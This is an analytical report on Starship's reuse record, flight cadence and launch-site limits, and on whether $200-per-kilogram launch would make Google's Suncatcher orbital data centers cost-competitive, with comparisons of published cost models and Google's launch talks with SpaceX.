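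The booster's low-fuel alarm could also matter for payload. If the booster really was short of propellant, SpaceX might have to hold more in reserve for the return, which would leave less for lifting cargo. A leak or a faulty sensor would not reduce payload once SpaceX fixed it. SpaceX was still investigating in mid-November.

#### Waiting for Starship 4

The 200-tonne figure is for Starship 4, a larger version that SpaceX has not yet flown. The day after the catch, Musk said its upper stage would be about 70 meters long, roughly 40% longer than today's, and would hold over 60% more propellant (Wall, 2026, *Elon Musk says SpaceX’s Starship, already the largest rocket on Earth*). The current stage holds 1,600 tonnes, so the new one would hold at least 2,560. At the study's fuel prices, the extra propellant would cost about $300,000 a flight, or $1.50 per kilogram of a 200-tonne payload.

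The new upper stage would have nine engines instead of six, bringing the total to 42, as in the study, if the booster keeps its 33. 凤凰网科技's *马斯克公布SpaceX星舰V4细节* (2026) also reports Musk's claim that a tanker version could deliver more than 200 tonnes of propellant per flight. Achieving that would strongly support the payload the study assumes, but propellant is easier to carry than folded satellites, which take up far more room per tonne.

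A NASA safety panel estimated that a Moon mission would need about 22 refueling flights. Musk expects the bigger tanker to reduce that to five or six, which at 200 tonnes each would deliver 1,000 to 1,200 tonnes of propellant. Delivering the same amount in 22 flights would require about 45 to 55 tonnes per flight, close to what Starship has carried so far. This comparison is rough, because the panel may have assumed a different total or allowed for propellant that boils away while the tankers wait in orbit.

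SpaceX was still planning Starship 4 in late November, according to Werner (2026) in *SpaceX Is Already Thinking About The Next Generation Of Starship*, and 凤凰网科技's account of Musk's announcement gives no date for a first flight. V3 suggests how long testing might take after that flight. SpaceX reached orbit four months after the first V3 flight and caught an upper stage nearly six months after it, and it has yet to recover a V3 booster. Starship 4 could arrive years from now and still be in service by 2035, but each year of delay means launching more of the 370,000 tonnes on a rocket with half the capacity, or at a faster rate near the end of the period.

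### Which stages have flown again?

According to *SpaceX launches Starship on ambitious 22-hour Flight 15 test* (Dinner, 2026), SpaceX has caught three Super Heavy boosters, all from the first version, and reused two of them. Booster 14 flew in January and May 2025, about four months apart, and Booster 15 flew in March and October, about seven months apart. SpaceX recovered neither after its second flight, so no booster has flown more than twice.

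Starship's 15 flights have therefore used 13 boosters and 15 upper stages, an average of 1.15 flights per booster and one per upper stage. The study's launch cost estimates assume ten or a hundred flights for every part. SpaceX planned to discard many of the stages during development, so these averages are weak evidence of how long a finished Starship would last. The study's reuse counts rest on design targets and experience with Falcon 9, because Starship has no comparable record.

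Ship 42, the upper stage that SpaceX caught in November, will not change that. Musk at first said its heat shield and engines looked good and that it might fly again after several weeks of inspection and maintenance. Within a week he decided to display it instead, according to Wall (2026), in *SpaceX will retire 1st Starship upper stage ever caught by 'chopsticks'*.

Retiring it is not necessarily a bad sign. SpaceX also put the first Falcon 9 booster it landed, in December 2015, on display at its headquarters. In March 2017 it reflew a booster for the first time, using a different one that had first flown nearly a year earlier, and its most-used boosters have since flown at least 35 times. Starship could improve in the same way, although its upper stage has to survive a much hotter return than a Falcon 9 booster does.

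### Why one catch doesn't settle the cost

The savings from catching a stage depend on how much SpaceX must spend before it can fly the stage again. The study assumes that refurbishment costs about 1% of the vehicle's cost, based on Falcon 9. For a rocket that costs $90 million to build, that is $900,000 a flight.

The 1% figure allows $900,000, which at an illustrative $150 an hour would pay for only 6,000 hours of work, or 150 people for one week, with nothing left for spare parts. If Ship 42 had needed the same 150 people for four weeks, their labor alone would have cost $3.6 million, or 4% of the rocket's price. Engineers would spend longer on the first ship to come back, so this isn't a forecast of routine costs.

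The heat shield is the part most likely to exceed that budget. Its thousands of tiles protect the upper stage as it enters the atmosphere, and SpaceX has to be confident in them before each flight. After Flight 13, Dan Rasky, a former NASA engineer who spent nearly four decades studying heat shield materials, called the current system "a dead-end for all missions that require full and rapid reusability". Rasky and two other spaceflight experts based their assessment on images of the ship, according to *Starship's Heat Shield Looked Great After Flight 13* (Lapointe, 2026).

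Musk later inspected Ship 42 itself, so his assessment is some evidence against that view. But he has an obvious interest in the result, and a shield that looks good after one flight may still need too much work between flights. Rasky's objection is about how quickly a ship can fly again as well as whether its shield survives. A ship that needed a month of tile repairs after every landing could still be reusable, but SpaceX would need many more ships and a large workforce.

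The Space Shuttle Discovery flew 39 times, nearly four times the lower reuse count assumed in the study, but each flight required months of expensive work on the ground.

#### How often will a catch succeed?

SpaceX has tried to catch an upper stage once and succeeded once. A system that failed half the time would have the same record half the time, so one success says little about how many ships SpaceX would lose over hundreds of returns. The number of successes in a row needed to show, with 95% confidence, that the true success rate is at least *r* is:

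successes needed = ln(0.05) / ln(*r*)

To show with 95% confidence that at least 90% of returns succeed, SpaceX would need 29 catches in a row, and to show 99% it would need about 300. This calculation treats every return as equally risky, although SpaceX will probably improve the design between flights, and engineers learn from sensor data and inspections as well. Even so, the study's hundred-flight estimate depends on losses being rare, and only a long flight record can establish that.

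SpaceX has more experience recovering boosters than upper stages. It caught three boosters before V3, which shows that the method works, but it lost the booster on its only V3 catch attempt. The new booster may only need a few fixes. For a low launch cost, however, SpaceX has to recover both stages on nearly every flight, and it has not yet recovered both on any flight.

Starship also has to be reused quickly if it is to fly often. The shortest interval so far between two flights of the same booster is about 131 days. At that interval, SpaceX would need 65 boosters to make 180 flights a year. With a one-week interval, it would need four. The first strong evidence on refurbishment cost will come when SpaceX flies the same upper stage several times, at short intervals and without replacing much of it.

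### Four flights a year, or 180

Starship had flown four times by early December, about 2% of the yearly average the study requires. A successful Flight 16 would bring the year's total to five, matching the most Starship flights in any earlier year, according to IT之家's *SpaceX计划将得州星舰发射频次提升至每年456次，正接受美国政府审查* (2026).

Starship flights are becoming more frequent. The gaps between the 2026 flights were 63, 66 and 46 days, and a launch on 16 December would make the next gap 33 days, which Lausson describes as the shortest yet. Flying every 33 days would give 11 flights a year, whereas an average of 180 flights a year requires one roughly every two days.

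Google's researchers expect a slow start, so the comparison with 2026 alone is a little unfair. If SpaceX flies Starship five times in 2026, it would need to increase flights by about 75% every year to make 1,800 more by the end of 2035, with some 780 in the final year. If each Starship carried 100 tonnes instead of 200, growth would have to reach about 92% a year, with nearly 1,800 flights in 2035. Fast growth is easier from a small base, and SpaceX already has experience with frequent launches. But Falcon 9 made fewer than 180 flights in 2025, 15 years after its first.

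Musk is aiming for 10,000 Starship launches a year by 2030, more than one an hour, according to Wall. To get there from five a year, the number of flights would have to grow almost sevenfold every year. That would mean about 33 flights in 2027, more than the FAA currently allows at Starbase. The target mainly shows the scale SpaceX wants, and the Suncatcher projection requires only a small fraction of it.

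Accidents can also interrupt the schedule. SpaceX waited 55 days between Flight 12 and its first attempt to launch Flight 13, partly because of the FAA's investigation. At one flight every two days, a 55-day pause would cancel about 27 flights. The FAA can let a company resume flying before an investigation ends if it finds no danger to the public, so a mature Starship might lose less time.

#### Where could SpaceX launch them?

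Every Starship so far has flown from Starbase. The FAA allows up to 25 launches a year there, along with 25 landings of each stage. SpaceX has asked to increase this in two phases, which the FAA's *Notice of Intent to Prepare a Programmatic Environmental Impact Statement* (2026) sets out:

| | Launches a year | Landings a year |
|---|---|---|
| Current limit | 25 | 50 |
| Proposed phase 1 | 100 | 200 |
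| Proposed phase 2 | 456 | 912 |

Phase 2 would begin within several years and would allow nearly two launches every weekday, with none at weekends. That would be more than enough for the study's average, but phase 1 would not be enough. The FAA was collecting comments until 7 December on what its review should examine, according to Jspace News' *FAA extends Starbase comments on SpaceX Starship plan* (2026), and has yet to publish a draft. The review will consider noise, wildlife, air quality and airspace closures, among other effects.

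Florida would add capacity, and Lausson reports that SpaceX is moving a booster there. Federal environmental studies have considered up to 44 Starship launches a year from Launch Complex 39A at NASA's Kennedy Space Center and up to 76 from a pad at neighboring Cape Canaveral. With Starbase's current limit of 25, the total would be 145 a year, short of the study's projected 180. Reaching 180 would therefore require at least the first phase of the Texas expansion as well as Florida, or another site.

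SpaceX plans a launch site in southern Louisiana that would cost up to $100 billion, according to IT之家. Spread over 370,000 tonnes of cargo, that would be up to $270 per kilogram, more than the entire launch price Google's researchers hope for. The spending makes sense only if the site handles far more cargo over a much longer time. At a million tonnes a year for ten years, it would add up to $10 per kilogram. The study's list of costs doesn't include launch sites, so reaching a flight rate high enough to lower the price may require spending that the estimate leaves out.

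Starbase is also poorly placed for Suncatcher, which needs a sun-synchronous orbit at 650 km, tilted about 98 degrees from the equator. In the proposal under review, rockets would leave Starbase on headings between 40 and 115 degrees, roughly northeast to southeast. From its latitude of 26 degrees, those headings lead to orbits tilted at most about 55 degrees. Turning an orbit by the remaining 43 degrees after launch would take a velocity change of about 5.5 km per second, far too much to be practical for heavy satellites.

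Google would therefore need SpaceX to fly Starship from somewhere else or get approval for a different route. SpaceX already launches some Falcon 9 rockets south from Florida toward the poles, so Starship might be able to launch from there too. The many launches proposed for Texas would help Google reach its chosen orbit only indirectly, by giving SpaceX practice and freeing rockets at other sites.

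## Would launch at $200 per kilogram make orbital data centers competitive?

Launch at $200 per kilogram would probably not make orbital data centers as cheap as ordinary ones. In most independent models that include more of the system's costs, the break-even launch price is about $50 to $150 per kilogram, assuming satellites become far cheaper to build. Orbital data centers could still attract customers who can't get power on Earth soon enough.

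Agüera y Arcas and colleagues do not claim that launch at $200 per kilogram would make orbital data centers competitive. Their study appeared in *Joule* on 1 October 2026, according to the reference list in *Space AI Infrastructure* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026). The study's comparison of launch and electricity costs leaves out buildings, other infrastructure, and the chips that an operator has to buy whether the data center is in orbit or on the ground. As a result, it does not show how small a share of the total cost electricity is.

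### How much can free sunlight save?

*To Boldly Go* (Nishball, Myana and Holbrook, 2026), a report for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, compares the cost of the same computers on the ground and in orbit. Its example is a 30.5-kilowatt cluster of 16 Nvidia B300 GPUs, a current type of AI chip. The costs are per GPU per hour, for 2026 technology.

| Item | On Earth | In orbit |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, servers and networking | $1.81 | $2.00 |
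| Building and cooling, or spacecraft and launch | $0.36 | $6.29 |
| Operations, including electricity on Earth | $0.21 | $0.36 |
| Total | $2.37 | $8.64 |

The estimate for a data center on the ground uses electricity at 8.7 cents per kilowatt-hour, a PUE of 1.35 and computers running at 80% of full power. Electricity then costs about 18 cents per GPU-hour, or 8% of the total cost. Even at 25 cents per kilowatt-hour, the top of the range in Google's study, electricity would be about 19% of the total.

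Free sunlight can save at most that share of the total. Even if the satellite and its launch were also free, the operator would save only about a quarter, because chips and servers account for the rest. Forethought estimates a similar split, with computing hardware making up $25.6 billion of the $37.6 billion per gigawatt that a data center on the grid costs over five years.

Electricity may be a larger share of total cost for Google, which designs its own chips and doesn't pay Nvidia's profit margin on them. But cheaper chips would also make the extra cost of a satellite a larger share, so they don't clearly make orbit more competitive.

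### What does a satellite add to the bill?

#### The spacecraft

Nishball and colleagues estimate that the satellite without its computers costs $3.1 million, including $1.6 million for launch. The equivalent share of a building on the ground costs $382,000. They take $1,400 to $1,800 per kilogram as today's launch price, well below the $3,600 in Google's study. Dividing the $1.6 million by their price gives a satellite mass of about a tonne, or 33 kg per kilowatt.

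At $200 per kilogram, launching that satellite would cost about $200,000. If nothing else changed, the total would fall from $8.64 to about $5.80 per GPU-hour, still nearly two and a half times the cost on Earth. Free launch would reduce the total only to about $5.40. The remaining $1.5 million, or about $49,000 per kilowatt, pays for the structure, solar panels, radiators, shielding, assembly and testing.

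That is the price of a small satellite built with today's technology, and mass production should lower it a great deal. Forethought estimates that the solar hardware already costs only about $1,200 per kilowatt, so much of the saving would have to come from the rest of the spacecraft.

#### Cooling

The cost of launching radiators, for example, depends heavily on the design. Forethought's two designs need about 2.8 and 5.7 kg of radiator per kilowatt, while Turyshev calculates 12.5 kg and the heaviest design in *The $200/kg Threshold* has 15 kg. At $200 per kilogram, launching these radiators would cost about $560 to $3,000 per kilowatt.

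Forethought's radiator designs are light because they use thin carbon-fiber panels that shed heat from both faces. Forethought estimates that cooling hardware would make up only 2% to 5% of the total cost of an orbital data center, less than cooling costs on Earth over a similar period. No one has flown such radiators at this scale. The International Space Station's radiators, designed in the 1990s, shed about 13 watts per kilogram, compared with 175 to 360 in Forethought's designs.

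A reader of Forethought's analysis argued that a radiator panel at 20°C would shed 522 watts per square meter instead of 633, because it would absorb more heat from Earth. Forethought accepted part of the correction but thought the true figure was above 633. If the reader is right, the radiator has to be 21% larger, but the satellite would be only about 3% heavier, since the radiator makes up 13% of its mass in Forethought's conservative case. Failing to improve much on the space station's radiator design would matter far more, adding over $8 billion per gigawatt at $250 per kilogram.

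Poor cooling also wastes chips that the operator has already paid for. *AI Infrastructure in Space* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that heat and available energy limited how much computing a Chinese research satellite, BUPT-1, could do. In another of the team's orbital tests, an AI model had to stop because of heat and then recover its work. Google's prototype has a similar limit and runs its chips for 15 minutes at a time.

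#### Repairs

Nobody can replace a dead chip in orbit, so each failure also leaves the panels and radiators that served it unused. Forethought estimates a loss of about 9% of chips a year, based on records from a Meta cluster of 16,384 GPUs that had 419 hardware failures in 54 days. At that rate, a satellite would have 62% of its original computing power after five years.

To account for losing 38% of the chips over five years, Forethought adds 38% to the cost of everything except the chips, including launch. This somewhat overstates the cost, because the chips fail gradually. The satellite would average about 80% of its original capacity over that period, so adding 25% would make up for the average loss. However, the failure rate comes from a data center on the ground, and launch vibration or radiation could raise it.

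Nishball and colleagues use a lower failure rate, with 3% to 6% of GPUs a year needing repair by a person. They give the satellite 20% spare chips and assume that radiation takes its computers offline 5% of the time. Together, these allowances raise the orbital cost from $8.64 to $10.91 per GPU-hour, while spares on the ground raise the ground cost only from $2.37 to $2.49.

#### Replacement and financing

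The computers last about five years on the ground or in orbit, but a building can house three generations of them. Nishball and colleagues assume that the ground facility lasts 15 years and a satellite lasts five, or ten if it is launched from 2032 onward. They also expect investors to demand a higher return on orbital data centers because the technology is unproven, 15% a year compared with 10.3% on the ground.

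With monthly payments at those rates, each $1 million spent on a facility costs about $131,000 a year on Earth and $285,000 in orbit. A satellite would therefore have to cost less than half as much as the building it replaces to match the building's annual cost, before counting the electricity it saves. Nishball and colleagues expect the difference in financing rates to disappear within about ten years, but the difference in lifespan would remain.

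#### Links to the ground

Google's first satellites can use radio, but a large constellation would need lasers to reach the ground, and clouds block them. Turyshev estimates how many ground stations an operator needs for at least one to have a clear sky:

stations needed = ln(1 − required availability) / ln(1 − chance of clear sky at each station)

If each station has clear skies half the time and their weather is independent, 99% availability takes seven stations. Turyshev puts the cost of an optical station at $5 million to $50 million, so seven would cost $35 million to $350 million. That is at most $350 per kilowatt when spread over a gigawatt of computing, although a constellation that large would probably need more stations to handle its traffic. For 10 megawatts, the cost is at least $3,500 per kilowatt.

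The type of work matters more than the distance. In Turyshev's example, a one-megawatt satellite with a single 200-gigabit laser terminal can exchange about 15 gigabytes with the ground for each kilowatt-hour its computers use. Generating text produces only roughly 0.04 gigabytes per kilowatt-hour, based on Nishball and colleagues' report that a B300 can generate about 5,100 tokens (short pieces of text) per second, at four bytes each. A chatbot's answers would fit easily within the link's capacity, but jobs that constantly move video or large datasets might exceed it.

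### What do the full cost models find?

In Forethought's model, a gigawatt of data center capacity on Earth costs $36.8 billion over five years with on-site solar and gas, $37.6 billion on the grid, and $42.5 billion with on-site solar and enough batteries to do without gas. The same capacity in orbit costs $48.2 billion at a launch cost of $250 per kilogram, $35.0 billion at $100, and $30.3 billion at $50. The two cheaper orbital cases also assume lighter computers and better cooling, so lower launch costs account for only part of the savings.

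Forethought doesn't publish a cost estimate for launch at $200 per kilogram, but its radiator figures imply satellites of about 35 to 44 kg per kilowatt. At those masses, an orbital data center would cost roughly $40 billion to $45 billion in total, or 6% to 20% more than one on the grid. Forethought estimates that orbital data centers would break even overall at around $100 per kilogram, well below the $250 at which the solar panels alone would match the cost of off-grid power on Earth.

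*The $200/kg Threshold* compares the costs of orbital and ground-based data centers, excluding the computers. At $200 per kilogram, its middle design costs $8.3 million per megawatt to launch and $8 million to build. The total of $16.3 million is more than the $10 million to $14 million per megawatt for a typical data center building on the ground. The design breaks even at launch prices of $48 to $145 per kilogram, which the paper rounds to $50 to $150 as a guide to when orbital data centers would be broadly competitive.

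Those figures compare purchase prices and leave out electricity and the difference in lifespan. If a building costs $12 million per megawatt and lasts 15 years, and its electricity costs what Nishball and colleagues assume, five years of the building and its power cost about $8.1 million per megawatt, ignoring interest. The spacecraft alone costs $8 million per megawatt and lasts five years, which leaves almost nothing for launch. If the building used off-grid power at 17 cents per kilowatt-hour, the break-even launch price would be about $100 per kilogram.

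In Turyshev's analysis, building and launching a satellite at 40 kg per kilowatt can cost no more than $250 to $1,000 per kilogram in total if the satellite is to match ground infrastructure at $10,000 to $40,000 per kilowatt. Launch at $200 per kilogram would leave $50 to $800 for building it. Each additional $1,000 per kilowatt for communications and operations would reduce the budget by $25 per kilogram. Wang and colleagues repeat the $250 to $1,000 range as a budget for building the spacecraft alone, which makes the target seem easier to meet than it is.

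The table compares the four models. The $200 results for Forethought and for Nishball and colleagues are new calculations from their published figures.

| Model | What it compares | Result at $200 per kg | Break-even launch price per kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought | Whole data center over five years, per gigawatt | $40–45 billion in orbit, $37–42.5 billion on Earth | About $100 |
| *The $200/kg Threshold* | Purchase price without computers, per megawatt | $16.3 million in orbit, $10–14 million on Earth | About $50–150 |
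| Turyshev | Satellite and launch against ground infrastructure | $50–800 per kg left to build the satellite | $250–1,000, including the satellite |
| Nishball and colleagues | All costs per GPU-hour, before spares | About $5.80 in orbit, $2.37 on Earth | None with 2026 satellites |

#### Why the models disagree

The estimates differ most on the cost of building a satellite. Nishball and colleagues put their 2026 satellite at about $49,000 per kilowatt, excluding launch and computers, compared with $8,000 in *The $200/kg Threshold*. Subtracting launch and the 38% repair allowance from Forethought's totals leaves about $3,000 to $5,000 per kilowatt in its $250 and $100 cases. Per kilogram, the three estimates are roughly $1,500, $190 and $90 to $120.

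The lower figures are for satellites that nobody has mass-produced yet. SpaceX mass-produces Starlink satellites, which is some reason to expect costs to fall, but a computing satellite needs more cooling and denser electronics. If building one still costs $1,500 per kilogram when Starship is cheap, even free launch won't make orbit competitive. If building one costs $100 per kilogram, launch at $200 per kilogram would be the larger expense.

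The results also depend on which costs are compared. In Forethought's model, putting a data center in orbit at a launch price of $200 per kilogram may add only 20% to its total cost, because most of that cost is chips, which are the same in orbit and on the grid. Excluding chips, the proportional gap is much larger, at up to $20 billion per gigawatt in orbit and $12 billion on the grid.

Consultancies are also divided. BCG estimates that orbital data centers cost 2.5 to 3 times as much as those on Earth today, and expects them still to cost about 1.5 times as much in ten years. Bain thinks the economics could approach parity if satellites generate more power for their weight and factories make them in larger numbers. It also says lower operating costs could be one of orbit's largest advantages, because electricity makes up most of a ground data center's operating budget. But operations account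 for only about 9% of the total in Nishball and colleagues' ground example.

### Why pay more for orbit?

A company might accept a higher cost if it could start computing sooner. Forethought says connecting to the grid can take five years in many parts of the United States. Nishball and colleagues put the wait in northern Virginia, the largest data center market, at about seven years. *The $200/kg Threshold* cites average queues of seven to ten years in Frankfurt, London, Amsterdam, Paris and Dublin.

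Delay is expensive because AI computing earns so much. According to Nishball and colleagues, bringing 200 megawatts online six months early is worth $400 million to $500 million, or $2,000 to $2,500 per kilowatt. In the five-year comparison above, the middle design from *The $200/kg Threshold* costs about $8,200 more per kilowatt than a building with grid power. A head start of roughly two years would cover the difference. The next generation of satellites would not have this head start if the ground site had its grid connection by then.

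Local opposition makes the delays harder to predict. Forethought cites an industry tracker's estimate that, by mid-2025, residents had blocked or delayed US data center projects worth more than $98 billion. A satellite operator deals mainly with two federal agencies, one for launches and one for radio frequencies, and can keep launching once its constellation is approved.

However, orbital data centers also face opposition. According to IBM, Amazon asked regulators to reject SpaceX's application for up to a million data center satellites, and astronomers objected to the satellites' effect on the night sky. A proposal of that size could attract much more opposition once large numbers of satellites are in orbit.

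Some customers might pay extra for security or independence. BCG gives the example of government data that must not cross national borders. *Evaluating Space-Based Data Center Architectures* (2026), from NSDPI, a national security institute at the University of Virginia, also concludes that strategic value may justify orbital data centers, even though their cost is unlikely to match that of data centers on Earth soon. Forethought thinks a data center in orbit would be harder to steal from but easier to destroy.

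#### Can power on Earth keep up?

A company that can't wait for the grid can also build its own power plant. Elon Musk's AI company xAI brought a data center in Memphis online in 122 days using on-site gas generators. Nishball and colleagues estimate that such power costs 11 to 17 cents per kilowatt-hour. At 17 cents, a GPU-hour in their example would cost about 7% more. That increase is near the bottom of the 6% to 20% premium for orbit in Forethought's model and far below the premium for a 2026 satellite.

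Nishball and colleagues expect on-site generation to provide half of new AI data center capacity by 2028, up from less than 7% in 2025. They describe four ways to get power, each harder than the last. Companies start with the grid, then convert sites such as bitcoin mines, then generate their own power, and finally pay for new factories to make turbines and transformers. Nishball and colleagues estimate that using all four could raise data center capacity outside China from 89 gigawatts in 2026 to as much as 338 gigawatts in 2030.

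Forethought, citing the research group Epoch AI, likewise argues that power is not a fundamental limit, because manufacturers can make more turbines and companies can combine gas with solar panels and batteries. These options have delays, since turbines have backlogs of several years and gas plants need air-quality permits. Technology companies are still investing in data centers on Earth, and Goldman (2026), in *Elon Musk is pushing to build data centers in space*, reports projections that spending on them will exceed $5 trillion by the end of the decade.

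Nishball and colleagues say the main constraint has already moved from electricity to chip factories, which can't make enough advanced processors and memory. Moving data centers into orbit wouldn't ease that shortage, and it would use some of the scarce chips as spares.

#### Room to grow

In the very long run, the case for orbital data centers rests on the Sun's output, which is more than 100 trillion times humanity's electricity production. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues think dawn-dusk orbits have room for terawatts of computing. Forethought estimates that powering 100 gigawatts of data centers on Earth with solar panels would take 5,000 to 10,000 square kilometers of land, which is a lot for one industry but would hardly be a limit for a country the size of the United States.

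Launch capacity is a nearer constraint. Turyshev calculates that American data centers' average power use will grow by 3.4 to 9.2 gigawatts a year between 2023 and 2028. Putting all of that growth in orbit, at 40 kg per kilowatt, would take 136,000 to 368,000 tonnes of satellites a year. At the upper end, SpaceX would have to launch about as much in one year as Google's learning curve requires over a decade. Orbit might therefore supply only a small part of the growth in the early 2030s, even if it eventually has more room than Earth.

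### When might orbit become cheaper?

Forethought quotes Musk as saying in January 2026 that space would be the cheapest place for AI "within two years, maybe three". In March he again said it might take only two or three years, according to IBM. Beals told NPR in October that it would take more than five years.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | When orbit could match or beat Earth on cost |
|---|---|---|
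| Musk | January 2026 | 2028 or 2029 |
| Forethought | May 2026 | 2029 to 2031, if Starship stays on track |
| Nishball and colleagues | June 2026 | About 2040, or near parity by the early 2030s if growth on Earth stalls |
| Beals | October 2026 | After October 2031 |

Nishball and colleagues' earlier date comes from what they call the "Elon Musk" scenario, in which the data center capacity added on Earth each year peaks in 2028 and then stays low for decades. Chip production keeps growing, so companies have chips that they can't place in data centers on Earth. In the base case, orbital data centers still cost about 30% more than those on Earth in the early 2030s.

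SpaceX and Google would also pay different amounts for launch. Forethought estimates that a Starship flying ten times, with 150 tonnes of cargo each time, would cost SpaceX about $93 per kilogram. In its model, that is low enough for data centers in orbit to match the cost of those on Earth. If SpaceX kept its Space segment's 57% margin, Google would pay about $216 per kilogram. SpaceX's own satellites could then be competitive while Google's were not.

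Even so, Musk's date is hard to defend. SpaceX has yet to refly an upper stage. By early 2029, it would have to fly both stages of Starship about ten times each and build computing satellites cheaply in large numbers.

On a podcast in February 2026, Musk predicted that within five years SpaceX would be launching a few hundred gigawatts of AI a year. At his figure of 10,000 tonnes per gigawatt, 300 gigawatts would weigh 3 million tonnes and take 15,000 flights a year, each carrying 200 tonnes. Beals expects a much slower shift, in which some work will be better suited to space and some to Earth for a long time.

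## What part did Starship play in Google's launch talks, and what came of them?

None of the main reports describes the talks as negotiations over Starship. Google confirmed in May 2026 that it had discussed future launches with SpaceX and other companies, but gave no details. Six months later, it booked a New Glenn rocket from Blue Origin, a SpaceX competitor, for Suncatcher's first heavy-lift launch in early 2029.

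### What Google confirmed

The Wall Street Journal first reported on 12 May 2026 that Google was negotiating a launch deal with SpaceX, citing people familiar with the matter. Its report, which also ran in the Greek newspaper To Vima, cited one of them as saying that Google was also talking to other launch companies. A Google spokesperson confirmed both points the same day: "We have been in discussions with SpaceX and others regarding future Suncatcher launches." McLaughlin (2026), in *Google in Talks With SpaceX, Others About Future Launches for Project Suncatcher*, quotes the full statement and adds that Google did not disclose the launch costs under discussion. SpaceX did not respond to reporters.

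The words "have been" show that the talks had started by 12 May, but none of the reports gives a starting date, or a price, number of launches or launch date for any deal. McLaughlin mentions Starship only as background, in a passage about SpaceX's search for new launch sites. Tom's Hardware's *Google reportedly in talks with SpaceX to launch its orbital data centers* compares Google's $200 per kilogram with the current price of launching on Falcon 9, which it estimates at $3,400 per kilogram or more for a customer. The $200 figure comes from the design study, not from the negotiations.

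The Straits Times' *SpaceX inks $38.7 billion computing power deal with Google* (2026) reported in June that a person familiar with the talks had told Bloomberg that Google and SpaceX were discussing launches of Google's "test products" for orbital data centers. That could mean the prototype that flew on a Falcon 9 in October or the two satellites due to follow in 2027, but it doesn't sound like a constellation that would need hundreds of Starship flights.

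| Claim about the talks | Support |
|---|---|
| Google discussed future Suncatcher launches with SpaceX and others | Google's statement |
| The talks with SpaceX concerned test satellites | One unnamed person, through Bloomberg |
| The talks concerned Starship | Inference from Google's design study |
| SpaceX offered, or Google asked for, $200 per kilogram | No report; the figure is the study's target |

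Some later accounts went further than the evidence. Tokos, for example, wrote in June that Google was in talks with SpaceX "to develop orbital data centers". Google had confirmed only that it was discussing launches, and a company can buy a launch without sharing its satellites or plans with the launch provider.

### Why Starship seems the obvious subject

It is still reasonable to infer that Google wanted Starship. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues doubt that SpaceX's Falcon rockets could reach $200 per kilogram, and their cost estimate is for a future Starship. If Google ever builds Suncatcher at full scale, it will want a rocket like Starship, and SpaceX is closest to having one.

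Google's timetable weakens the inference for May 2026. In a Fox News interview in November 2025, Pichai said Google would put "tiny racks of machines" into satellites, test them and then scale up. He thought orbital data centers would seem more normal in "a decade or so", which is about when launch would become cheap enough under the study's projection. Google therefore needed a few test launches first and would not need Starship in quantity for years.

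A Starship launch was also hard to buy with confidence that spring. The rocket had not yet reached orbit, and version 3 first flew ten days after the Journal's report. Launches from Starbase, its only active site, could not reach Suncatcher's sun-synchronous orbit on the flight paths under review. For a launch in the next year or two, SpaceX could offer Falcon 9, which had a long flight record.

Customers sometimes book a rocket well before it is ready, as Voyager did when it chose Starship for its Starlab space station. The published accounts don't rule out that Google and SpaceX were discussing a similar booking, or an option to buy Starship flights in the 2030s.

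### What the two companies wanted

#### SpaceX's reasons to sell

SpaceX was a month away from selling shares to the public when the talks became known. According to Babu and Singh (2026), in *Google in talks with SpaceX for Suncatcher orbital data center project*, orbital data centers were one of the main reasons for the sale because they would need so much capital. A launch contract with Google would have given investors some evidence that another large technology company was willing to spend money on them. It would also have added a customer for the rockets SpaceX was developing.

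SpaceX's shares began trading on 12 June at an offering price of $135, which valued the company at just under $1.8 trillion. It isn't possible to tell how much the reported talks contributed to that valuation. Investors had already heard the previous week that the AI company Anthropic was interested in working with SpaceX on several gigawatts of computing in orbit.

The two companies also had a difficult history. Musk helped found OpenAI in 2015 partly as a counterweight to Google's AI work, after falling out with Google co-founder Larry Page over AI safety. In Babu and Singh's view, a Google partnership would mean Musk was making peace with a second AI rival before the share sale, soon after doing so with Anthropic.

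#### Google's stake in SpaceX

Google was an early investor in SpaceX and owned 6.1% of it at the end of 2025. Google executive Don Harrison sits on SpaceX's board. Bloomberg calculated that SpaceX's merger with xAI in February 2026 probably reduced Google's share to about 5%. A stake of that size was worth roughly $90 billion at the offering price.

Google's 5% stake in SpaceX does little to make launches cheaper for Google. If Google paid $100 million for a launch and SpaceX kept 57% of that, the margin its Space segment had in 2025 before research and development, Google's share of the profit would be less than $3 million. Google would gain even that only if SpaceX paid the money out or its share price rose to reflect it.

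SpaceX's share price matters much more to Google as an investor. A 0.1% rise would add about $90 million to the value of Google's stake, roughly the price of a heavy-lift launch. Google therefore has some financial reason to want SpaceX's orbital business to succeed, even though the two companies would compete in it. This is not evidence that the stake influenced the launch talks, and Google's eventual choice of Blue Origin suggests it was not decisive.

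#### Buying from a competitor

SpaceX has applied to launch up to a million data center satellites of its own. Even if each weighed only 370 kg, much less than a Starlink v2 mini, a million would take all 370,000 tonnes in the study's learning-curve projection. SpaceX could then reach the flight rate that Google's researchers hope for and still have few launches to sell. A customer offered an acceptable price might have to wait years for a rocket.

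Amazon's Leo satellites compete with Starlink, but Amazon still bought three Falcon 9 launches from SpaceX after a shareholder lawsuit, then quietly ordered ten more at the end of 2025. *Amazon Secures 120 Launches from Blue Origin for Leo Network* (Jack C., 2026) reports that those ten have yet to begin because of SpaceX's backlog. The delay shows that a contract with SpaceX doesn't guarantee a prompt launch, but not that SpaceX treats competitors worse, since a backlog can delay every customer.

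Musk has promised to treat competitors fairly. On 6 May, less than a week before the talks became public, he announced a plan to rent computing capacity to other AI companies and wrote that SpaceX already launches hundreds of satellites for competitors "with fair terms and pricing". He added that SpaceX would reserve the right to take the capacity back if a customer's AI harmed humanity.

That condition matters to a company that rents SpaceX's computers, as Anthropic may do in orbit. Google would own its satellites, and SpaceX would have no control over the computers once they were in space. But the satellites in Google's design last about five years, and if Google had no other launch provider, SpaceX could raise the price of launching replacements or delay them.

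### A separate deal for computers on the ground

Google and SpaceX signed a contract soon after the talks became public, but it was for computing on the ground. SpaceX disclosed on 5 June that Google would pay it $920 million a month until June 2029 to use 110,000 Nvidia GPUs, along with other processors and memory. A Google Cloud spokesperson called it "bridge capacity" to meet demand for Gemini Enterprise, Google's AI service for businesses.

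The Straits Times gives the start date as October 2025, probably a misprint for October 2026. Payments starting in October 2026 would run for 33 months and total $30.4 billion, close to the article's figure of about $30 billion. Payments starting a year earlier would total $41.4 billion. The $38.7 billion in the headline is the same $30 billion converted to Singapore dollars.

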